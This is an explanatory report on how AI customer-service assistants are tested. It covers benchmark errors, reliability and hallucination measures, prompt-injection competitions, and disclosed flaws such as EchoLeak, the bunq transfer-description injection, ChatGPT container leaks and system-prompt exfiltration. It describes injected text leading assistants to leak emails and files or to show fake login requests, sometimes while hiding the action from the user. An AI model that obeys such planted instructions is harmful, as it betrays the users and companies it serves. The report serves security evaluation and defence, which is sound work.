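Scores have since roughly doubled. At the start of December 2026, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The Code's archive of the firm's posts shows that it has replaced the banking test in its main index with 657 simulated office workflows, so some of the newest models may be missing from the ranking. Even the top-ranked model left almost half of the banking requests unfinished or handled them wrongly.

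For the voice tests, Sierra simulates callers who have accents, interrupt, and phone from noisy places on poor connections. Voice products from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. Text models that don't reason before replying completed about 54%, and those that do completed about 85%. Many calls went wrong at the identity check, because one misheard letter in a name or email address can block every later step. Barres has since written that voice assistants closed most of the gap to the non-reasoning text models in about eight months.

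Published scores are often hard to compare because developers don't report the settings, instructions and amount of computing power they used. Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard* marks a result as verified only if the developers submit the full record of the conversations.

### Faulty tasks and what they do to old scores

Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues found that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors. Some briefs were ambiguous, and some asked for flights on dates that had already passed. Some answer keys listed the wrong passenger details. Others required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade, so an assistant could pass only by breaking the policy.

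An assistant that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would have scored 52% on the original set. The top score on *TAU-bench Airline*, an older leaderboard run by Princeton University's HAL, is 56%. Because of the faulty tasks, this score cannot show that the best assistants of 2025 failed almost half of their customers.

In Princeton HAL's later *Benchmark* tables, the highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones, which gives an idea of how much the faulty tasks distort scores. They probably also made GPT-4o's 2024 score of 35% too low. Adding a fixed correction to old scores would not work, because models differ in how many faulty tasks they happen to pass.

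Scores can also be too high. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed one group of results from the older leaderboard because the worked examples given to the assistant included tasks from the test.

Sierra corrected tasks in all three original areas (airline, retail and telecom) when it released τ³. It drew on an audit by Amazon and on corrections from outside contributors, including Anthropic. Airline scores from before and after March 2026 may therefore come from materially different tests.

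### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 sound airline tasks to test whether more accurate models are also more dependable. They added GAIA, 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They defined two to four measures for each of their four dimensions of reliability, twelve in all.

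| Dimension | Measures | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | They ran each task five times and compared the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | They made tools fail with 20% probability, renamed and reordered fields, and paraphrased each task five ways |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | They asked the model after each task how confident it was and compared the answer with the result |
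| Safety | Rule violations, severity of violations | Another language model checked the record of each task |

Discrimination is the chance that a successful task received a higher confidence rating than a failed one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An assistant that reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help a shop decide which refunds to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is based on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

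The researchers measured robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency did not improve much. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

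Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded a request. Rewording matters more to a shop, because tools fail only occasionally, while every customer words things differently. The newest models broke the rules less often. In every model, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, still covered the same 15 models in late November 2026. Averaged over both sets of tasks, their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales are not comparable, because robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and never falls below 0.84. Even a very poor model therefore has a high overall score, with little room to improve. Predictability varies more, from 0.43 to 0.84. The claim that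 reliability "lags" accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the score.

Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. That implies roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks ended differently from one run to the next, even though the customer and request were the same. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

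The team corrected two mistakes. The first version, announced in Normal Tech's *New Paper*, covered 14 models and gave a consistency of zero to any task with mixed results. A task solved four times in five therefore scored zero, the same as one solved about half the time. Under the corrected formula, a task solved four times in five scores 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they had access to or from websites that had copied them. They blocked access to both and reported that the general trend held.

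The study is also limited to two sets of tasks, with only one set of surrounding software for each. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so an ordinary product may be less consistent than the models were in the study.

The dashboard has no results for the strongest models of late 2026. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* gives some reason to doubt that newer models are necessarily steadier. Toloka, a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same tasks with the same tools and simulated user. GPT-5.6 did worse on both single and repeated attempts. However, Toloka collected the two sets of runs at different times, and the results on some of its alternative measures were consistent with no difference between the models.

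How much inconsistency a company can accept depends on whether someone checks the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful to an employee who checks its work, but is unacceptable if it acts on its own.

### Long conversations and other languages

People rarely state everything they want in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects accuracy. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into pieces, which a simulated user supplied one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the complete instruction at once.

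When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the loss came from spreading the information over several turns, not from splitting it up. Models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then stick to it. Their best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad runs grew much wider. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may lose less.

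*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a set of 281 travel-planning tasks, also includes information that arrives in stages. Each simulated customer has fixed requirements, such as a maximum price, and a goal, such as the cheapest trip or the most amenities. Most of the leading models met all the fixed requirements in 70–90% of tasks but found one of the best available plans in only 20–60%, although the customers had explicitly asked for the best.

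The stronger models made errors in fewer than 1% of their tool calls. They mostly failed because they stopped searching too soon, and they did better when they were allowed to write small programs to search the database. A customer would be unlikely to notice this failure, because the plan she receives is valid and she never sees the cheaper one.

Most tests of assistants are in English. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated the τ² tasks into Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino and Mandarin, one layer at a time. Three models completed an average of 62% of tasks with everything in English and 61% with only the conversation in another language. With the policies, database content and tool descriptions translated too, the average fell to 51%, ranging from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin.

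The assistants seem to converse well enough in these languages but make more mistakes when the company's rules and records are written in them. Their most common errors were leaving out a required action, breaking a guideline and misunderstanding the task. They rarely made badly formed tool calls.

A company cannot infer consistency in another language from English results. Models that completed more tasks in English also tended to complete more in the other languages, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. For consistency over three attempts, the correlation was 0.88 for Mandarin but 0.49 for Thai. Translation errors may explain some of the loss, though native speakers who reviewed samples found serious errors in at most two items per language. The three models were not the strongest of 2026.

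### Why wrong answers persist and sound confident

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because their developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", and developers who select models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

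If a test deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is three points. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

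The τ-bench score has the same weakness. An assistant gets zero whether it refunds the wrong item or wrongly declines to act, although the first mistake costs a real shop more.

Some false statements come from learning to imitate text rather than from grading, according to Kalai and colleagues. A person's birthday may appear only once in the training material, and other people's birthdays don't help to predict it. A model that has not retained the date can still produce a plausible one, and the sentence will read just like one about a birthday it has learned correctly. People usually take hesitation in speech as a sign of doubt, but a model's fluent guess carries no such sign unless the model has been trained to express uncertainty.

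Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across economically important fields, to measure how much models guess. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

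The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Suppose a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, but only 12% of its replies are false. A second model that answers 30 correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 63 has a rate of 10%. It gives fewer false answers than the first model but leaves most questions unanswered.

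Models released in the same season ranged from 4% to 59%, which fits the argument about incentives. If guessing were an unavoidable result of the technology, leading models would probably not differ so much. How often a model guesses also appears to change between versions. Zieminski, a product manager who writes a newsletter on AI, reported 86% for GPT-5.5 on the same test, although Artificial Analysis has since revised it.

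These rates are a poor guide to how a shop's assistant will perform, because it answers mainly from the shop's documents instead of from memory. They are more relevant when a customer asks something the documents don't cover, since the assistant then has to decline, hand the customer over to a person or guess.

### What simulated customers cannot show

The models that play customers also make mistakes. Qin and colleagues had outside reviewers read 198 replies from their simulated customers. In 6.1% of the replies the customer invented a fact, and in 4.0% it mishandled the information it was supposed to reveal. If a customer gives four replies per conversation and the invented facts are spread at random, about a fifth of conversations would contain at least one invented fact.

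Nguyen and colleagues used another language model to count the simulated customer's critical errors, meaning errors that depart from the customer's intentions or cannot be put right. The rate was 21% in English and up to 31% in the fully translated tasks. Because a model did the counting, these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that some of the failures blamed on the assistants began with the simulated customer.

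Such mistakes tend to make an assistant look worse than it is, but other features of the tests make it look better. Each brief has exactly one correct outcome, and the simulated customer starts with a clear request and the order number. Real customers may describe the wrong product, change their minds, attach a blurred photograph or give up halfway. COMPASS varies how talkative, attentive and trusting its simulated customers are, in 108 combinations, but its designers did not measure how common those traits are among real customers.

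Tests also contain a different mix of requests from the one a real company receives. A benchmark may include one unusual exchange and one routine cancellation, while a shop may receive hundreds of routine cancellations for every unusual exchange. An assistant that scores 80% on the benchmark could therefore fail far more or far fewer than 20% of the shop's customers. To estimate the failure rate, the shop would need to weight the results by its own mix of requests. Audits of live assistants can then check the estimate.

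A simulated customer also has nothing at stake. It disappears when the conversation ends, so it never finds out that a promised refund did not arrive or has to decide whether to use the assistant again. T-Tech could count how many people came back within 48 hours because its customers were real.

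## Controlled tests of how well assistants resist attack

The simulated customers in tests such as τ-bench are not hostile. To measure how an assistant handles an attacker, researchers keep the mock company but plant hostile text in something the assistant will read.

In a controlled test, researchers might write an email intended to make a shop's language-model assistant send a customer's address to a stranger, then include it among the morning's emails that an employee asks the assistant to summarise. They record whether the employee received the summary and whether the assistant sent the address. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

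Both results matter because an assistant that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero, but the shop could not use it. An assistant might also send the address and still write a flawless summary, so the employee would have no reason to suspect anything.

### AgentDojo and the limits of a fixed test

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests assistants on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases that combine a task with a hostile goal. It simulates an office's email and files, a bank, a travel service and a team messaging system. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the hostile text goes where an outsider's words would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Software then checks the final state of the simulated system, as in τ-bench.

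The test also gives the assistant each hostile task as an ordinary request from its user. If a model cannot make a bank transfer when its user asks for one, its failure to make one for an attacker is not evidence that it resists attacks.

The measured success rate of attacks depends on how successes are counted. *INFUSE* tested 19 models and judged the attacks in two ways. A language model that read the records counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while automatic checks counted 15.4%.

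A fixed test is easy to repeat, and it makes comparison fair because every model faces the same attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) used AgentDojo to evaluate a second model that checks tool calls before they run. But fixed attacks don't adapt when they fail, and AgentDojo's developers described theirs as "relatively simple".

*StepGuard* also used a newer test, AgentDyn, in which some instructions from third parties are helpful. Shops receive such instructions when, for example, a delivery company emails to say that a parcel needs a new label. A defence that ignored every outside instruction would score very well on a test where all of them were hostile, but it would fail on AgentDyn.

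### Two public competitions

In a red-teaming competition, people try to break a system with its owner's permission and win prizes for succeeding. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The models acted as agents with simulated tools and written rules in 44 scenarios. In one, an agent acting as a medical clerk could look up 100 patients' records but was allowed to discuss only the current user's, and participants tried to get someone else's. Across all scenarios, more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once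 in each scenario.

Attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as a purchase the rules prohibit, the rates were 36.8% through outside material and 4.2% through the chat. These averages must use a different basis from the overall count, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The two kinds of attack also targeted different behaviours, so some of the gap may be because the behaviours targeted through outside material were easier to trigger. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a shop should worry more about attacks in the messages it receives in its inbox than about attacks typed into its chat window.

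The second competition covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The agents used business tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

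The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for some of the models, using results from Gray Swan (2025) for the first competition and from Dziemian and colleagues for the second.

| Competition | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1.47% |
| First | GPT-4o | 2.41% |
| First | GPT-4.5 | 2.58% |
| First | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.49% |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
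| Second | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Second | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Second | Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Second | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The rates from the two competitions are not comparable, because the second usually had a stricter definition of a successful attack. The assistant had to carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the competition's criteria in only about half of those cases. The 16% is probably the more relevant figure, because a shop that refunds a stranger loses money whether or not the reply mentions it, although staff have a better chance of reversing a refund they know about.

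Averages also don't show how many scenarios a model fails in. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Anthropic proposed the second competition and advised on its design, and Anthropic's models did best. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not deliberately go easier on one company's models. The chosen scenarios could still have happened to suit some models better than others.

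Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. However, the bound does not account for more skilful attackers. OpenAI ran an automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an internal copy of the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

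### What the laboratories report about newer models

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Some cards give the chance that a single attack succeeds, and others give the chance that at least one of several attacks succeeds, which is higher.

Anthropic reports how often attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, which it released in the summer of 2026. The test, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported 15-attempt rates of 2.6% and 2.8% for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser.

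Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external test of indirect injection.

OpenAI updated its results for the GPT-5.6 family in August 2026. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol, the most capable of the three models. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

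The 0.05% figure needs particular care because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI said its earlier models were "highly vulnerable" to this attacker. The training evidently worked against GPT-Red, but an attacker with different methods might succeed more often.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says in its safety summary that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol, but handling a user's harmful request is a different test from resisting an instruction hidden in an email.

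Google has published less information that a buyer could use. The system card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute rates for prompt injection, according to VentureBeat. In an outside test, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic's 0.2% for Claude and OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 cannot be compared directly, because the two companies used different attacks and scenarios. Even testing models with the same attacker can favour some of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November, warns about comparing models when the attacker was trained against Claude.

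### From one attempt to many

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a 1% attack success rate against an attacker who combined and adapted several known techniques, and describes even this rate as a meaningful risk.

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is the same calculation as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, but it counts the attacker's successes instead of the assistant's. It is relevant to security because a thief needs only one success.

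Real attempts are not independent, so the formula, which assumes they are, can be inaccurate. The table shows how far its predictions from the single-attempt rate differ from the companies' own measurements. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

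| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, 28-scenario test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, 28-scenario test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured figures are lower in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeed in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, the success rate is 1% after one attempt on each scenario and still 1% after 100. If each attempt instead has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, attacks will succeed in about 63 of the 100 scenarios after 100 attempts on each. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so a shop also needs the rate for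 many attempts, preferably for each scenario separately.

An attacker who sees how an assistant responds can improve the next attempt and reuse whatever works. For several models in the second competition, attacks began to succeed more often after roughly 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an effective approach. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A shop's assistant could therefore be vulnerable to an attack first developed against another company's assistant.

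An attack that works once may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but in some cases a large minority failed. A single failed repeat of a reported attack therefore doesn't show that a company has fixed the problem.

### Attackers who adapt

Google DeepMind found that defences for Gemini that looked strong against fixed tests did much worse against testers who adapted their attacks, according to SecurityBrief. A low attack success rate on a fixed test therefore shows resistance only to the attacks in that test, and a determined attacker may well succeed more often.

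The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varied more than ninefold depending on which attacks were used. In the second competition, 0.5% of all attempts against it succeeded, and those attempts included participants' failed experiments. When the researchers reran their collection of attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 2.5% worked on it. In the benchmark of especially strong attacks, the single-attempt success rate was 4.7%.

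Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes the related point that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, goes further and argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. Zou helped run both competitions and so has an interest in promoting them, but the evidence mostly supports the argument.

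Fixed tests also become less useful over time. After the first competition, the organisers collected 4,700 of its best attacks into a benchmark. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20–60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models did so in nearly all of them. By the summer of 2026 Claude models resisted almost everything in that benchmark, so Anthropic replaced it, according to TechFeed. Some of this improvement may not extend to new attacks, because the organisers give AI companies the attacks that worked on their models, and training on those improves resistance to similar attacks but not necessarily to new ones as much.

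Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and had held six rounds by August 2026. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports this approach because real attackers also keep changing their methods.

A buyer who reads a published rate should ask who carried out the attacks, whether the attackers could adapt, how many attempts they had, and whether the company had trained the model on similar attacks.

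### Are more capable models more resistant?

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher GPQA scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from fairly strong to zero.

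Capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. In the first competition, GPT-4.5 was no more resistant than GPT-4o, although it was much larger and did better on capability tests. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, attacks succeeded most often against the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

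Among Claude models, by contrast, the more capable ones seem to resist attack better. Opus 4.5 was more resistant than Sonnet 4.5, which was more resistant than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8. But developers can also train a model specifically to resist injection. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on realistic attacks and reported a lower attack success rate with no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. The need for this extra training suggests that ability alone does not produce resistance.

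Newer models from companies that work on the problem are becoming harder to fool, probably more because they are trained to resist attacks than because they are more capable in general. Upgrading to a more capable model therefore may not make a shop's assistant safer, particularly if the shop changes supplier at the same time.

### What the tests leave out

The competitions mainly tested models, whereas customers use complete products. In the second competition, the organisers asked companies to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models. These filters can make a large difference. VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent with reasoning switched on, from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, they reduced the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

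Reasoning before replying may also affect how well a model resists attack. The organisers had switched reasoning off for most models to be fair to those without it. In later reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it, but results from one model are not enough to establish whether reasoning helps in general.

Gray Swan has begun to address this gap with a three-week public contest in which participants attack agents together with the software that surrounds them in production. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

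Each company decides what its assistant is allowed to do, so no general test can cover those permissions. For example, two shops might use the same model, with the same attack success rate, but only one might let the assistant send refunds to any card. A thief who fooled the assistant could take money only from that shop.

The tests cannot show how often people will attack assistants in everyday use. The first competition awarded prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first, so participants had a reason to try every scenario. A thief would concentrate on assistants that can move money or reveal valuable data, and might ignore a shop's assistant if the refunds are small and easy to trace. In the second competition, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect a small group of enthusiasts, whose methods and patience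 may differ from those of criminals.

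## Security flaws found in assistants already in use

Researchers also look for flaws in live products, where the company has chosen the data and tools and runs its own filters and permission checks. Others search the public web for text planted to influence AI tools, which gives some idea of what attackers try outside prize competitions.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An attacker outside the company could put hostile instructions in an ordinary email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything. Copilot could retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question and then leak other material it could read on the employee's behalf.

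Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated indirect injection on Bing Chat two years earlier, when the assistant mostly read public web pages. EchoLeak showed that the same kind of attack could work on an assistant connected to companies' internal documents.

### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

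The online bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. Anyone who sends a customer money can write a description of the transfer, which the assistant read. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report that an attacker could plant hostile text in this description by sending just €0.02. In their controlled demonstration, when a customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant showed a false request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

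The assistant could see real transactions and mention them to make the request more believable. The attack needed no tool that moves money and no way to send data out, because a deceived customer might hand over her login details herself. Removing one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" would therefore not have been enough to protect her. She would also have had good reason to trust a message in her bank's own app.

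A thousand such transfers would cost only €20, though the sender would need each customer's account details. The bank had filters of a kind that easily catches crude attacks, but the researchers' text got past them because it looked like ordinary transaction data on its own.

Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a company that sells security for AI assistants. They discussed several remedies with bunq, including:

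- keeping descriptions away from the model when a question does not require them
- separating data more clearly from instructions
- restricting the links that the assistant can show
- monitoring its replies for unusual behaviour

A restriction on links is probably the most dependable of these, because ordinary software can enforce it. By the time the case study appeared on 29 April 2026, Blue41 and bunq had confirmed together that the changes worked, but that date doesn't show how long bunq took. The case study describes no attacks on real customers.

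### Two hidden channels in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI runs them in isolated environments called containers, which are not supposed to have direct access to the internet or to other users' containers. In 2026 researchers at the security company Check Point found two gaps in this isolation.

One flaw in ChatGPT was a hidden connection to the internet from the container where it runs code. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could use this connection to leak a user's messages and uploaded files. A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured, could do the same. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Check Point published its findings more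 than five weeks later.

Check Point Research published the second flaw on 8 September 2026. Different users' containers could not contact one another, but they all got software packages from the same internal service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could attach text to an item in that service and any other container could read it. Two accounts could therefore exchange data through the service, which OpenAI had set up partly to avoid giving containers internet access.

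The hostile instruction could reach the victim through a prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's account. Conversations and files were also at risk, but someone who had not connected any apps had less data at risk, as Gulf News' *Users are urged to be careful about what they connect* points out.

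The victim received a normal answer to a normal question. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only sign of the theft was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT recorded after it had read the data. A user who noticed the label would have been too late to stop it.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. According to *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the channel was already gone when Check Point finished its report. *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (Security Arsenal, 2026) reports no known abuse of the flaw against ChatGPT users. However, Check Point told medianet that the same internal service was involved in a later break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weak point was therefore probably more dangerous than the lack of known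 ChatGPT victims suggests.

Shutting down the service closed a way for data to leave, but it did not make the model better at recognising hostile instructions, so another gap in the isolation could expose the same emails.

### Support chatbots that did not check who was asking

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing companies' customer-service chatbots. He earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. He presented the results in August 2026 at DEF CON, an annual security conference in Las Vegas.

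One flaw involved a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, explains that some chatbots accepted a forged sender address as proof of identity. This let De Ceukelaire make the assistant send a deceptive message from the company's real support address to anyone he chose. As at bunq, the recipient would have little reason to doubt the message.

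The channels in this case were the chat window and the support inbox, and the assistant had access to the company's outgoing mail. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* also covers ways to bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the user's phone, and ways to obtain codes meant for other people.

Heaton separates this problem from prompt injection. Even an assistant that never follows a hostile instruction can do harm if it carries out reasonable requests for the wrong person. The imaginary shop could prevent misuse of its transcript feature with an ordinary software rule that sends transcripts only to the address already on the signed-in customer's account.

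Two other presentations at DEF CON dealt with assistants already in use. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports on a month of authorised attacks on two workplace assistants, one for IT support and one for software developers. Both were connected to systems such as email and code storage. The assistants acted with the broad permissions of their own service accounts instead of those of the employee making the request, which made them confused deputies.

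In *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag tested a live support chatbot with permission. Anyone with a web browser could obtain its complete standing instructions and a description of its internal tools without logging in. An attacker can use the tool description to see which actions are worth attempting, though neither the description nor the instructions are customer data.

Heaton does not say how many companies De Ceukelaire tested or how quickly they fixed the flaws. Companies that paid him bounties accepted his reports, but they may not have fixed every flaw. It is also unclear whether criminals had used the flaws before he found them.

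### How quickly companies respond

Where the report and repair dates are both public, repairs have taken weeks or months. The repair for EchoLeak took about four months. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI received a report of a flaw in Codex, its coding assistant, on 16 December 2025 and had fixed the flaw by 5 February 2026, 51 days later.

Researchers sometimes struggle to reach the right person. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes how hostile comments on websites could alter or expose what ChatGPT had saved about a user. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply. A week later OpenAI asked for the details of the support ticket, and Tenable had to explain that it was reporting a security problem. OpenAI had not yet released a fix when Tenable wrote the advisory.

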